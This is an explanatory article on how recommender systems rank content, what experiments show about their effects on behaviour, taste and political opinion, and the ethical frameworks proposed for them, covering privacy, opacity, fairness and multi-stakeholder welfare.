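# Ethical frameworks for recommender systems that shape cultural and personal preferences

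## How does a recommender system decide what to show, and who is affected?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular user. The items may be posts, songs, films, products or, on a dating app, other people. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube, Spotify, Netflix, Amazon and Tinder all depend on such systems because each holds far more than anyone could look through. A recommender makes selections for each user separately, many times a day, whereas a newspaper editor makes one selection a day for all readers. The user's response to each selection influences the next.

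What counts as a good recommendation depends on the setting, and the designer picks the standard before the software predicts anything. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges*, observe that an online shop may call a recommendation good if a purchase follows, while a news service may aim for relevance and use clicks as a proxy. A hotel-booking site that tries to help people choose well has a harder job, since it would have to consider what travellers want and how well they make decisions.

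### Content-based and collaborative filtering

Most recommenders use one or both of two methods. The first, content-based filtering, compares items. If a listener has played a lot of Portuguese guitar music, the system looks for tracks whose descriptions list the same genre, language or instruments. It needs data about the tracks and this listener, but not about other listeners.

Collaborative filtering compares users' records. If many listeners who played the same guitar music also played a certain Cape Verdean singer, the system recommends that singer to others who play the guitar music, even though no label on the tracks connects the two. As Milano and colleagues point out, this lets a system build a fairly accurate profile of someone even when it holds little data about them, provided enough other users share theirs.

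A recommender may group users in ways that nobody would recognise. In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Brown (2026) compares recommenders with insurance actuaries, who also predict what one person will do from what similar people have done. Actuaries use categories that people apply to themselves, such as 23-year-old male drivers, but a recommender can group users by any pattern that helps prediction. A recent purchase of a novelty sweater may be more useful than age or gender.

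Both methods use behavioural signals, which are recorded actions that the system treats as evidence of what a user wants. The Future of Free Speech's *Recommendation System Explainer* (2025) separates explicit signals, such as ratings, likes and searches, from implicit ones, such as how long a user watches and what they click or ignore. Implicit signals are plentiful because they require no effort from the user, but they are ambiguous. In Brown's example, a person stops on a video for twelve seconds, and the record is the same whether the person enjoyed it, hated it or had turned to talk to a spouse.

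### The four stages of a feed

Platforms keep the details of their systems secret, but the general design is well known. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed it from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and repeatedly found the same four stages.

1. **Moderation.** Automated filters take out items that break the law or the platform's rules, such as copyright violations or nudity. Some doubtful items stay in the pool with a flag that will cost them points later. This stage usually runs once for all users; the other three run afresh for each person.
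2. **Candidate generation.** The system cuts what may be millions of items down to about 500 that could plausibly interest this user. Where people follow accounts, the candidates are mostly new posts from those accounts. Elsewhere a small, fast model does the cutting, often as a rough imitation of the larger model used for ranking. An item that falls out here has no second chance, however well it would have scored.
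3. **Ranking.** Each remaining item gets a number for how valuable it would be to show it to this user now, and the system sorts the items by that number.
4. **Re-ranking.** Ranking scores every item on its own, so the top ten may all concern the same scandal. Re-ranking looks at the list as a whole and spreads out topics and authors. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, has applied a penalty to successive posts from one author.

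The variety that re-ranking adds often has a commercial purpose. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) explains that a monotonous feed may hold users' attention better in the short term but tire them over months.

The stages are less distinct in real systems. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a post's path through the code that X, formerly Twitter, released in 2025. X gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user follows and accounts the user does not. It filters them before and after ranking, then mixes in advertisements and other modules. These are the same jobs that Thorburn and colleagues describe, in a slightly different order.

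### The value model

The ranking stage needs a formula that combines many predictions into one score. This is the value model, and Brown gives a simplified version taken from Thorburn and colleagues:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Value} = {} & 1\cdot\Pr(\text{like}) + 3\cdot\Pr(\text{comment}) + 10\cdot\Pr(\text{share}) + 4\cdot(\text{expected dwell time}) \\
& - 6\cdot\Pr(\text{fake account}) - 7\cdot\Pr(\text{low-quality news}) - 10\cdot\Pr(\text{clickbait})
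\end{aligned}
$$

The first line forecasts engagement, meaning how likely this user is to like, comment on or share the post and how long they will spend on it (dwell time). Engineers train models on past engagement to produce these forecasts. The second line contains estimates about the post itself, each of which lowers the score.

Take two posts with invented numbers, and let dwell time be in minutes. Both come from genuine accounts and neither is news.

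| Term | Weight | Post A: estimate | Post A: points | Post B: estimate | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Share | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.4 | 1.60 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.50 |
| **Total** | | | **1.56** | | **1.95** |

Post B goes first, although the user is four times as likely to like Post A. The result is also fragile. Raise the estimate that B is clickbait from 0.05 to 0.09 and B drops to 1.55, just behind A. Remove dwell time from the formula and A wins by 0.36 to 0.35. That second change is a realistic one: Twitter's 2023 formula apparently contained no prediction of dwell time, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

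The score combines predictions of how a user will react with weights for how much each reaction is worth. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the predictions as forecasts and the weights as judgements by the platform. Later data can show that a forecast was wrong, but it can't show that a share is worth ten likes unless someone has first said what the feed is for.

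X's published weights show how freely a platform can change how much each user action counts. In 2023 a predicted reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one reply counted as much as 27 likes. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that, under those weights, copying a post's link counted about 20 points, or 40 times a like. By early December the weights had changed again. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the public code by the commentator Mick, puts a like at 0.708 and a predicted "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August.

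Platforms set their weights in several ways. Some favour one kind of engagement, as YouTube does with watch time. Facebook has used different weights for different users. Others use software to find the weights that most improve a single overriding measure, such as how many users come back. Even a layout change can mean the weights have to be revised. If designers enlarge the like button, more people press it, and a like becomes weaker evidence that someone valued the post.

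### The feedback loop

The forecasting models learn from past engagement, and users can engage only with what they see. So the system learns from behaviour that its earlier choices helped produce.

Suppose Post B goes to the top of many feeds. It gains exposure, meaning a larger share of users' attention, and so draws comments and shares, which are added to the records. The next round of training raises the model's forecasts for posts like B, so the next post of that type starts from a better position. Meanwhile, few of the users who would probably have liked Post A see it, so their interest goes unrecorded. An engineer who checks the forecasts against the records will find that they match, partly because the system's own ranking affected which posts drew comments and shares.

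The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes how designers, users and creators also adapt to what happens on a platform. It gives the example of American politicians who became less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention. Creators then post more of whatever the ranking formula promotes.

One partial remedy is exploration, in which the system deliberately shows some items whose appeal is uncertain to learn whether users like them. Milano, Taddeo and Floridi note in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems* that the best choice for the current user may be an item the system already predicts they will like, while users as a whole may benefit more if the system experiments.

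### Behaviour, preferences and beliefs

A loop of this kind could change three things about a person, and discussions of recommenders often run them together.

Behaviour is what a person does, such as clicking, watching, buying or scrolling past. It is the easiest of the three to change, and the only one the platform records directly. A song gets more plays at the top of a playlist than at the bottom, even if nobody likes it more.

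Preferences are what a person likes or wants. A listener's preferences have shifted if they go looking for a song after a playlist has dropped it.

Beliefs are what a person takes to be true, for example about vaccines, about how many people share an opinion, or about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with content aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative. The system may instead have chosen the content based on her London neighbourhood, but she has no way to tell.

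People's behavior, tastes and beliefs can each change without the others. Someone may watch more celebrity gossip without liking it any more than before, or pick up a false belief about a vaccine while clicking as usual. A rise in clicks is therefore poor evidence of a change in taste, and researchers need experiments that measure behavior, tastes and beliefs separately to find out how much recommenders change any of them.

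### Who gains and who loses

Milano and colleagues sort the stakeholders, everyone whose interests a recommender affects, into users, providers, the platform and society.

Recommender systems help users choose from more options than they could review themselves. But users may also waste time on poor suggestions, lose privacy through the data collection that good suggestions depend on, and lose some control over what they pay attention to.

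Providers, such as musicians, sellers, publishers, video makers and hotels, supply the items that a system recommends. A place in the ranking can bring them income or an audience, but only one item can come first. Spotify's large audience attracts musicians, but newcomers have a harder time finding listeners there because they compete with famous artists.

The platform needs revenue and returning users, and this can conflict with the interests of the people it serves. For example, a dating service that finds someone a perfect partner may lose a customer. Advertisers also have a stake, according to a Lawfare analysis of Instagram, because they pay for the service and want their advertisements kept away from harmful content.

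Recommender systems can affect society beyond their users. Milano and colleagues mention a wildlife reserve that suffers because a system keeps recommending a route through it, shops that lose trade to Amazon without ever selling there, and a population whose herd immunity falls as misinformation about vaccines spreads. Because none of these parties clicks on anything, the system has no behavioural data from which to learn about their losses.

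The categories can overlap. On a dating app the users are also the providers, and a streaming service that makes all its own films is both platform and provider. The categories help readers see whose interest a given adjustment serves. Online shops, for example, often rank less popular products higher than the forecast for the individual shopper would place them. That is a bias if only the shopper's interest is considered, but it may still be a legitimate aim for a shop with a large catalogue, and it helps small sellers. Milano and colleagues argue that designers should write such aims openly into the system's objective, where others can weigh them.

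### Recommenders built on language models

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are changing how recommender systems work internally. Bekavac and Mayer found that X uses its own model, Grok, in moderation, in labelling posts and in ranking. According to Mick, X's code now includes labels that Grok applies to posts that fish for replies, and a post with that label earns no points for the replies it is likely to get. The public code leaves out one switch, so outsiders cannot confirm that the rule is in force. *Weight Coding* (2026) describes a system at Pinterest in which a generative model proposes candidates and a separate ranker scores them. In the paper's experiments, language-model agents edit the internal parameters of both. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the company is working on merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram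 and Threads.

A change in a recommender system's design does not necessarily change what it learns from. The ranker that X published in January 2026 has the architecture of a language model and uses no hand-made features, but still works from the user's engagement history, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

The second, deeper change is at the user's end. A conversational recommender takes requests in plain words, so a user can ask for less gossip and more local news, then correct the result. This gives the system a direct statement of what the person wants the feed to be, which clicks cannot supply. The value model still requires judgement, though. If the user asks for less gossip but keeps clicking on it, somebody has to decide whether the request or the clicks should count for more.

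Brown sees two further difficulties. First, many users ignore the controls they already have, although this finding concerns buttons such as "see fewer posts like this" and may not apply to conversation. Second, people can ask only for what occurs to them, so a listener who specifies every playlist in advance will seldom find music she did not know she might like. Brown therefore suggests that a conversational system should also tell users which groups their habits resemble and ask whether they want to see more of what those groups enjoy.

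## How much do recommendations change what people like, do and believe?

The evidence is strongest for changes in behaviour. When researchers alter what a recommender shows, people soon play, watch or follow different things. The evidence on tastes and opinions is more limited, and the effects are mostly small, although one experiment found a change in political feeling after only a week. Most of these experiments ran for minutes or weeks, so they don't show how a recommender affects someone over ten years.

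### Taste

The best-known laboratory work on taste is *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013). Participants saw a rating that a system had supposedly predicted for them, then gave their own. Their ratings moved towards the ones they had been shown.

In the first of three experiments, about 200 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Some saw an invented prediction of 4.5 stars out of 5, some saw one of 1.5 stars, and a control group saw none. Among people who saw the prediction beforehand, the high group rated the episode 3.48 stars on average and the low group 2.78, compared with 3.22 in the control group. The gap between the high and low groups is about 0.7 of a standard deviation (a measure of how much ratings vary), which is a fairly large effect. When the experimenters described the system making the predictions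 as still in testing, the gap shrank to 0.25 stars, too little to distinguish from chance.

The second experiment used a working algorithm. Its 197 participants saw either the algorithm's actual prediction, a prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, or no prediction. Relative to the actual predictions, people shown raised predictions gave ratings about half a star higher than people shown lowered ones. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and each star added to or taken from a prediction moved their rating by about 0.35 stars.

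It is less clear that anyone's taste changed. The prediction had much the same effect whether people saw it before or after the episode. A number shown afterwards can't have changed how much they enjoyed watching, so it must have affected how they turned the experience into a rating. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that people construct a preference when someone asks for it, using the displayed number as an anchor. A simpler reading is that unsure viewers took their answer from the prediction. Since the survey came straight after the episode, it can't show whether the high group was any keener to watch another one a week later.

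*Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019), a laboratory follow-up by the same team, found that displaying predicted ratings graphically reduced the bias but did not remove it. Because the original researchers ran the study, it is not an independent replication. It also tested predictions that users could see, whereas most feeds influence people by selecting and ordering items and never show a score.

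Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) compared music that Spotify listeners found for themselves with music that the service recommended. Recommended listening was associated with less variety, and listeners whose habits broadened over time did so by moving away from recommendations. That pattern alone doesn't show that recommendations narrow taste, because someone who is growing curious about jazz may start searching more. The researchers also ran a randomised experiment, in which recommendations worked better on listeners whose habits were already narrow, so part of the link may come from who uses recommendations.

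In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned users to receive personalised or non-personalised podcast recommendations, so that they could isolate the effect of personalisation. Both kinds of recommendation were meant only to increase podcast listening. Personalisation increased listening, narrowed the range of podcasts each person played, and made users' choices less alike. Some of the effect appeared in podcasts that people started from other parts of the app. This is closer to evidence of a preference shift than click counts are, since those listeners were choosing outside the personalised slots. However, someone continuing a series the system had once suggested would leave the same record whether or not their taste had changed.

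### Political opinion

Two recent experiments changed what people saw on X without the company's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports the first. An earlier version appeared as *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they scrolled. A language model checked each political post for eight traits, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four traits counted as polarising.

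The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with their normal feeds, some spent a week with the polarising posts pushed far down, and others spent a week with extra ones added. The first group saw about 91% less of this material than its control group, and the second saw about 23% more than its own control group.

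The day after the experiment ended, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), a standard measure of affective polarisation, or hostility towards political opponents. People who had seen fewer polarising posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls, and people who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with three years or more of change in American attitudes. The estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warming and 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling. The evidence is stronger because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as the hypothesis predicted.

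Anger and sadness also changed by about four or five points out of 100 in surveys that the extension displayed inside the feed, but the final survey showed no reliable difference in either emotion. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so it is unlikely that many gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The second experiment tested X's own algorithm. In 2023, users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment.

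Switching the algorithm on moved the opinions of people who had been using the chronological feed in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index combining policy priorities with views on current events. These users were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

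The effect may have run in only one direction because the algorithm changed whom people followed. Gauthier and colleagues found that newcomers to the algorithmic feed had started following more conservative activists, and would still have followed them after returning to the chronological feed. Conservative accounts would then have supplied 60% more posts in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who never switched. People who had used the algorithm for years had presumably already followed similar accounts, so switching it off left much of its influence in place.

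Another possible explanation is that the people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it deliberately and may respond differently to new material. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but could not adjust for differences such as a desire for control. This group was also much smaller than the other, at about 1,200 people.

The account-following explanation bears on a well-known null result. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that the change substantially altered the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues point out that the Meta study tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off. They found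 the same null result when they did this on X, but switching the algorithm on did have an effect. They also cite a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook altogether, and so stopped seeing the accounts they followed there, became less polarised.

Many people have worried that YouTube's recommendations trap viewers in a filter bubble, where each suggestion resembles what they have already watched. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, for 23 minutes on average. After each video, the site recommended four more. Some participants got two from each side of the argument, while others got three that agreed with the video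 they had just watched and one that opposed it.

The lopsided lists changed what people watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than from balanced lists, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. But random clicking would have produced a difference of about 12 points because the lists offered different mixes of videos, so these choices don't show that people's tastes changed.

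The recommendations hardly changed people's attitudes. The two exceptions in the first three experiments were conservative shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both in the third. The survey could detect persuasion, because the opening video, which the researchers assigned at random to moderates, had a larger effect than the recommendations that followed. In the fourth experiment, people could not choose their videos, and some watched a sequence that grew steadily more extreme, but this did not produce substantial polarisation either. Liu and colleagues also describe a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but did not detectably change their attitudes.

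### Why some experiments find effects and others do not

Duration alone doesn't explain the pattern. Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about the other party in one week, while seven weeks of X's algorithm did not change those feelings.

The change the researchers made seems to matter more, especially how closely it matched what they measured. Piccardi and colleagues removed or added posts that were hostile to political opponents, then asked people how they felt about those opponents. Switching on X's algorithm changed many things at once. It showed people more entertainment, more political activists and 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did. Opinions about Ukraine and the Trump investigations shifted, perhaps because both were in the news and people were still making up their minds. Party loyalties tend to be older and firmer. On the imitation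 YouTube site, the researchers put one more like-minded video in each list of four, on subjects that Americans had argued about for decades.

The effect also depends on the platform and the period. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, and the change in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents. An algorithm that boosted liberal and conservative posts alike might push people in opposite directions and leave average opinion unchanged. X has also rebuilt its ranker since then, so the 2023 result is poor evidence of what the current one does.

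All these results are averages, so a warming of two degrees could mean that almost everyone warmed slightly or that a few people warmed a lot. Piccardi and colleagues found no reliable difference between Democrats and Republicans, but Liu and colleagues caution that experiments like theirs could miss a small group of unusually susceptible people.

### Can people's habits broaden while a culture narrows?

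A recommender can broaden what each person consumes while making people's choices more alike. Suppose a fado fan, a metal fan and a jazz fan each play ten tracks a week, eight by a favourite artist and two by another artist in the same genre. A recommender then introduces all three to the same two pop stars. Each listener drops the second artist and now plays the favourite twice and each star four times.

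| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Artists each person hears | 2 | 3 |
| Unevenness of each person's listening (Gini) | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Overlap between any two people's artists | 0% | 50% |
| Artists that anyone hears | 6 | 5 |
| Share of all plays going to the top two artists | 53% | 80% |

Every listener has a more varied week, yet the group hears fewer artists and two stars take most of the plays. The Gini coefficient in the second row is a common measure of inequality. For a person who has played $d$ artists, with $w_i$ plays for artist $i$ and an average of $\bar{w}$ plays per artist, it is

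$$
G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} |w_i - w_j|}{2d^2\,\bar{w}}
$$

A score of 0 means every artist gets equal plays, and a score near 1 means a few artists get almost all of them. For two artists with 8 and 2 plays, the score is 12/40, or 0.30. The same formula, applied to total plays across a catalogue, measures how concentrated attention is within a culture.

In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in a simulated shop based on real Amazon purchase histories. Each simulated customer sometimes took a recommended item and otherwise chose unaided, and the recommender was retrained on the resulting purchases. Individual customers bought a wider variety of products, while total demand concentrated on fewer products. Medium and heavy buyers accounted for most of the added variety. Customers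 became more alike under some algorithms but not others.

In a larger study, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, the same team (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) added music data. They ran eight recommenders for two simulated years on Amazon purchases and listening records from Last.fm, varying the adoption rate, meaning the share of choices that came from recommendations, from 0 to 100%. On the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient for all purchases under one algorithm rose from 0.71 with no recommendations to 0.95 when all choices came from them. Under the same algorithm, when the adoption rate rose from 20% to 80%, purchases of coffee, the most popular item, rose 36% and purchases of electrical outlets fell 86%. The average overlap between customers' purchases more than doubled under three of the eight algorithms as adoption rose from 0 to 100%.

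In the Last.fm music data, by contrast, the overlap between listeners rose by at most 15%, and the top artists gained almost no new listeners. One algorithm made individual listening more even, but only by spreading plays across artists people already knew. A lower Gini score, which indicates more even listening, therefore doesn't always mean that someone has discovered new artists.

Field evidence on music also weakens the concern that everyone will end up listening to the same things. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) reports that people who joined Spotify listened to a wider range of music. A wider range makes chance overlaps between listeners more likely. After adjustment for this, listeners became less alike, and the effect grew over time. The recommender is only one part of Spotify, but the result is consistent with the podcast experiment, in which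 personalisation also made users less alike.

When Barlacchi and colleagues compared runs of the 2026 simulation after two years, higher adoption usually went with more varied individual consumption. Within any single run, however, each person's consumption grew less varied over time, and they call the apparent gain illusory. That may be too strong, since on the music data the heaviest users of recommendations still finished with more even listening than people who used none. Variety also declined at every adoption rate tested, including zero, so recommendations can't be the whole cause.

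### What happens over years

The simulations cover two years, longer than any of the experiments, but they reveal little about how taste changes. In the 2026 model, the formula for an unaided choice includes an item's popularity, a bonus for rarity and random noise. Past purchases make some items more likely to come up, but the simulated people have no tastes, such as a liking for jazz, that a recommender could change. Designers can use simulated preference shifts to compare systems before release, provided they build preferences into the model and check them against real people.

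Experiments on real people, by contrast, can be too short to detect effects that build up slowly. Suppose a recommender moved opinion by 0.01 standard deviations a month. After seven weeks the shift would be about 0.016, far too small to detect in the X experiment, where the margin of error on the main index was about 0.085 either way. At the same rate, the shift would reach 1.2 standard deviations after ten years, which is very large. But it might also fade after a month, as people got bored or turned to other sources. The results of a seven-week experiment would look the same in both cases.

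Running the experiment for longer would help, but participants drop out. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, more than a fifth of the people assigned to a feed did not finish, despite being paid. Platforms also change their algorithms without notice, so a five-year experiment might test a dozen different algorithms.

Listening records can cover many years and show how real people change, but they don't show how the same people would have changed under a different recommender. Someone who listens to more country music at 40 than at 30 may have followed the recommendations, moved to Nashville, or had children who choose the music in the car.

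Changes in a whole culture are harder still to measure, because the people an experiment compares live in the same culture. If recommendations make songs shorter or politicians ruder, both groups are exposed to the change, so there is no difference between them to measure. A platform could learn more than outsiders can by keeping a random group of users on an unchanged feed for several years and regularly asking them what they like and believe. But those users would still have friends on the new feed and hear music by artists who had adapted to it.

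## What should an ethical framework for recommender systems cover?

An ethical framework for recommender systems has to cover more than influence on preferences, because a recommender can reveal a user's illness, make a musician's work hard to find, or show different jobs to two equally qualified people without changing anyone's tastes. Published frameworks differ a good deal in what they include. Some list the ways a system can harm its users, others weigh the interests of everyone affected, and others start from human rights.

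### Six areas of concern

Milano and colleagues published the first systematic review of the subject in 2020. Their search of five academic databases produced 533 results, which they cut to a final set of 37 works. They found six areas of concern:

- Content: a system may recommend material that is harmful, or that offends a user's values or local norms.
- Privacy: it collects, stores and infers personal information.
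- Autonomy and identity: it may nudge people, encourage compulsive use, or sort them into categories they would not recognise.
- Opacity: users can't tell why they see what they see.
- Fairness: it may serve some groups worse than others.
- Social effects: it may cut people off from opposing views, or let a small, very active group push its favourite items to the top.

Early proposals for dealing with content were mostly filters. One research team wanted to screen recommendations against a database of a region's accepted norms, and another suggested a filter that each user could adjust. A more ambitious proposal was for a recommender that would help whole societies live well. Milano and colleagues doubt that anyone could build it, since people have argued for millennia about what a good life is. They also warn that a government could use an ethical filter to keep citizens away from politically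 sensitive material.

They then sort the concerns by whether the system makes someone worse off or violates a right, and by whether the harm has already happened or is only a risk. Designers can often measure how well off someone is (their utility). A right limits what others may do to a person, even when doing it would benefit many people. The table gives an invented case for each combination. One involves an A/B test, in which a company tries a change on randomly chosen users to see how they respond.

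| | Immediate harm | Exposure to risk |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | A hotel site sends a wheelchair user to a hotel with no lift | A shop runs an A/B test of a new ranking on 50,000 customers, who may get worse suggestions |
| Rights | A job site shows engineering posts to men more often than to equally qualified women | A video service stores viewing records that would reveal users' sexuality if they leaked |

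The right-hand column matters because creating a risk can be wrong in itself. A doctor who treats a patient negligently wrongs the patient even if the patient recovers. Likewise, the video service wrongs its users by storing their records carelessly, even if nobody steals them.

Some of the placements in the grid are debatable. Milano and colleagues class privacy as a matter of risk because they are mainly worried about what someone might later do with the data. But if a company works out that a user is pregnant before she has told anyone, it has arguably already wronged her. Milano and colleagues also put opacity in the utility row, although they object to it because it reduces autonomy, which they treat as a right. Designers can still use the grid as a checklist by asking all four questions about each feature.

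How much each concern matters depends on the system. *Ethics of Food Recommender Applications* (Karpati, Najjar and Ambrossio, 2020) applies the same six concerns to apps such as Yuka, which gives every shopper the same health rating for a food product. Without personal profiles, most of the worries about identity disappear. The designers' idea of "healthy" then matters much more, because it shapes the ratings every user sees.

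### Five problem areas in online shopping

Paraschakis, a computer scientist, organised the problems by the work that a shop's engineers do. In *Algorithmic and Ethical Aspects of Recommender Systems in e-Commerce* (2018), a thesis that included a survey of more than 30 e-commerce platforms, he set out an ethical framework for recommendation. Milano and colleagues list its five problem areas:

1. User profiling, where a shop may gather data without explicit consent.
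2. Data publishing, where someone may identify customers in records that a shop has released without names.
3. Algorithm design, where a shop may favour the products it most wants to sell.
4. User interface design, where the layout may steer people's choices.
5. Online experiments, where customers may get unequal treatment without knowing that they are in a test.

This arrangement is practical because an identifiable team is responsible for each problem. Paraschakis's main remedy is an "ethical toolbox" of controls that let customers decide how the shop uses their data, remove marketing bias and opt out of experiments. His user study supported the idea's feasibility.

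Milano and colleagues object that such controls shift responsibility from the company to the user. People who understand the settings get much better protection than those who don't, although both have the same rights. Users' choices can also reveal private information to the platform, as when someone blocks videos about miscarriage.

Evidence about how people use controls strengthens the objection. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) reports that no more than a few percent of users ever use most recommender controls. It also cites research in which controls that did nothing made people more satisfied, and other research in which people failed to notice large effects from controls that worked. Mozilla researchers found YouTube's controls confusing and often ineffective, according to Tech Policy Press' *Moving toward more responsible recommendations*.

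Controls still have some value, but a framework can't rely on them for basic protection. Stray and colleagues suggest collecting feedback during ordinary use, for example with a "respect" button beside a comment. *Beyond Algorethics* (2025) spreads responsibility across regulation, interdisciplinary research and education.

### Privacy

Privacy problems can arise at four points. A company may collect or share data without consent. Once the company has stored the data, someone may steal them or identify the people they describe. The company may also infer things that users never disclosed. Collaborative filtering makes such inferences possible even about people who have shared very little.

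Suppose that 2% of a shop's customers have diabetes, and that the shop knows who many of them are because they buy glucose test strips. Their records show that 30% of customers with diabetes buy a certain foot cream, compared with 3% of other customers. For a brand of sugar-free sweets, the figures are 40% and 5%. Nadia has never bought test strips or mentioned her health, but she buys the cream and the sweets. If the two purchases are otherwise unrelated, the odds that she has diabetes are

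$$
\frac{0.02}{0.98}\times\frac{0.30}{0.03}\times\frac{0.40}{0.05}\approx 1.63
$$

That raises the probability from 2% to about 62%. If Nadia hides the sweets from the shop, the estimate is still 17%. She can't withdraw the percentages in the formula, because they come from other people's purchases. A collaborative filter may start recommending test strips without using the word "diabetes", and anyone who sees Nadia's screen can infer that she has it.

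Stray and colleagues distinguish three senses of privacy: the familiar one, in which a platform discloses someone's information directly to other people; what the system knows or infers about a person; and what its recommendations indirectly reveal. Nadia's case involves the last two.

The usual technical remedies deal mainly with leaks. Storing data in separate places reduces what a thief can take, and encryption makes stolen data harder to read. Differential privacy adds random noise so that a system's output barely depends on any one person's record. This would make it hard to learn what Nadia had bought from someone else's recommendations. But the shop could still infer that she probably has diabetes, because other customers' records would show the link between foot cream and diabetes.

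Consent is also a weak protection for privacy, because people can agree to share a purchase history but can hardly agree in advance to conclusions that nobody has drawn yet. To protect privacy, a framework therefore needs rules about which inferences a company may make and use, as well as which data it may collect.

### Opacity

An explanation could help Nadia learn what the shop has inferred. Amazon, for example, labels some suggestions "Because you bought" and lets customers say whether it should keep using that reason, as *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems* (2019) describes.

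Milano and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explanation. Suppose a shop recommends a brand of dog food to Alice. A counterfactual explanation identifies what would have changed the recommendation: if she hadn't looked at dog collars, she wouldn't have seen dog food. A factual explanation gives the reasons the system picked this brand for her. This is more useful for deciding whether to buy, but harder to provide. The calculation may involve too many steps to summarise, and it draws on the records of people Alice doesn't know, so she can't judge how far to trust them as she could a friend who recommended a dog food.

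Explanations can also affect the recommendations they explain. If a shop tells customers that it recommended a kettle for its popularity, more of them may buy it, and the feedback loop then makes the system more likely to recommend it over other kettles.

When an app promotes a value such as health, its users need to know how that value is defined. Karpati and colleagues want designers to state the criteria a product must meet, who chose those criteria, and why anyone should trust that person's judgement.

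Outsiders such as regulators and researchers need different information. Stray and colleagues argue that publishing the source code has limited value because the code is enormous and may reveal little without the data it runs on. They discuss instead a change log in which a company records the aim of each change to the ranking, the data it had and what it altered. An entry might read, "To improve news quality, we ranked sources lower if fact-checkers often rate them false." Readers could then dispute the aim as well as the method.

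### Welfare economics and rights

In their review, Milano and colleagues noticed that most of the literature judged recommenders from the position of the person receiving the recommendation. In their follow-up paper on multi-stakeholder systems, they therefore also considered providers, the platform and society. They found that these systems use a method from neoclassical welfare economics, in which people are better off when they get what they prefer, and their choices reveal their preferences.

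The method has known weaknesses. Someone who keeps choosing sugary snacks over fruit may also care about their health, so offering more snacks may leave them worse off. Economists speak of "laundering" such preferences, or working out what a person would want if they had the facts right and made no errors of judgement. This requires comparing the person's choices when the same options are presented in different ways, and a recommender seldom has such comparisons. When a family shares one Netflix account, the system may also end up satisfying preferences that no one in the family has.

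Recommenders pose a further problem because they can help create the preferences they then satisfy. The method counts satisfying such a preference as a gain, whatever the preference is.

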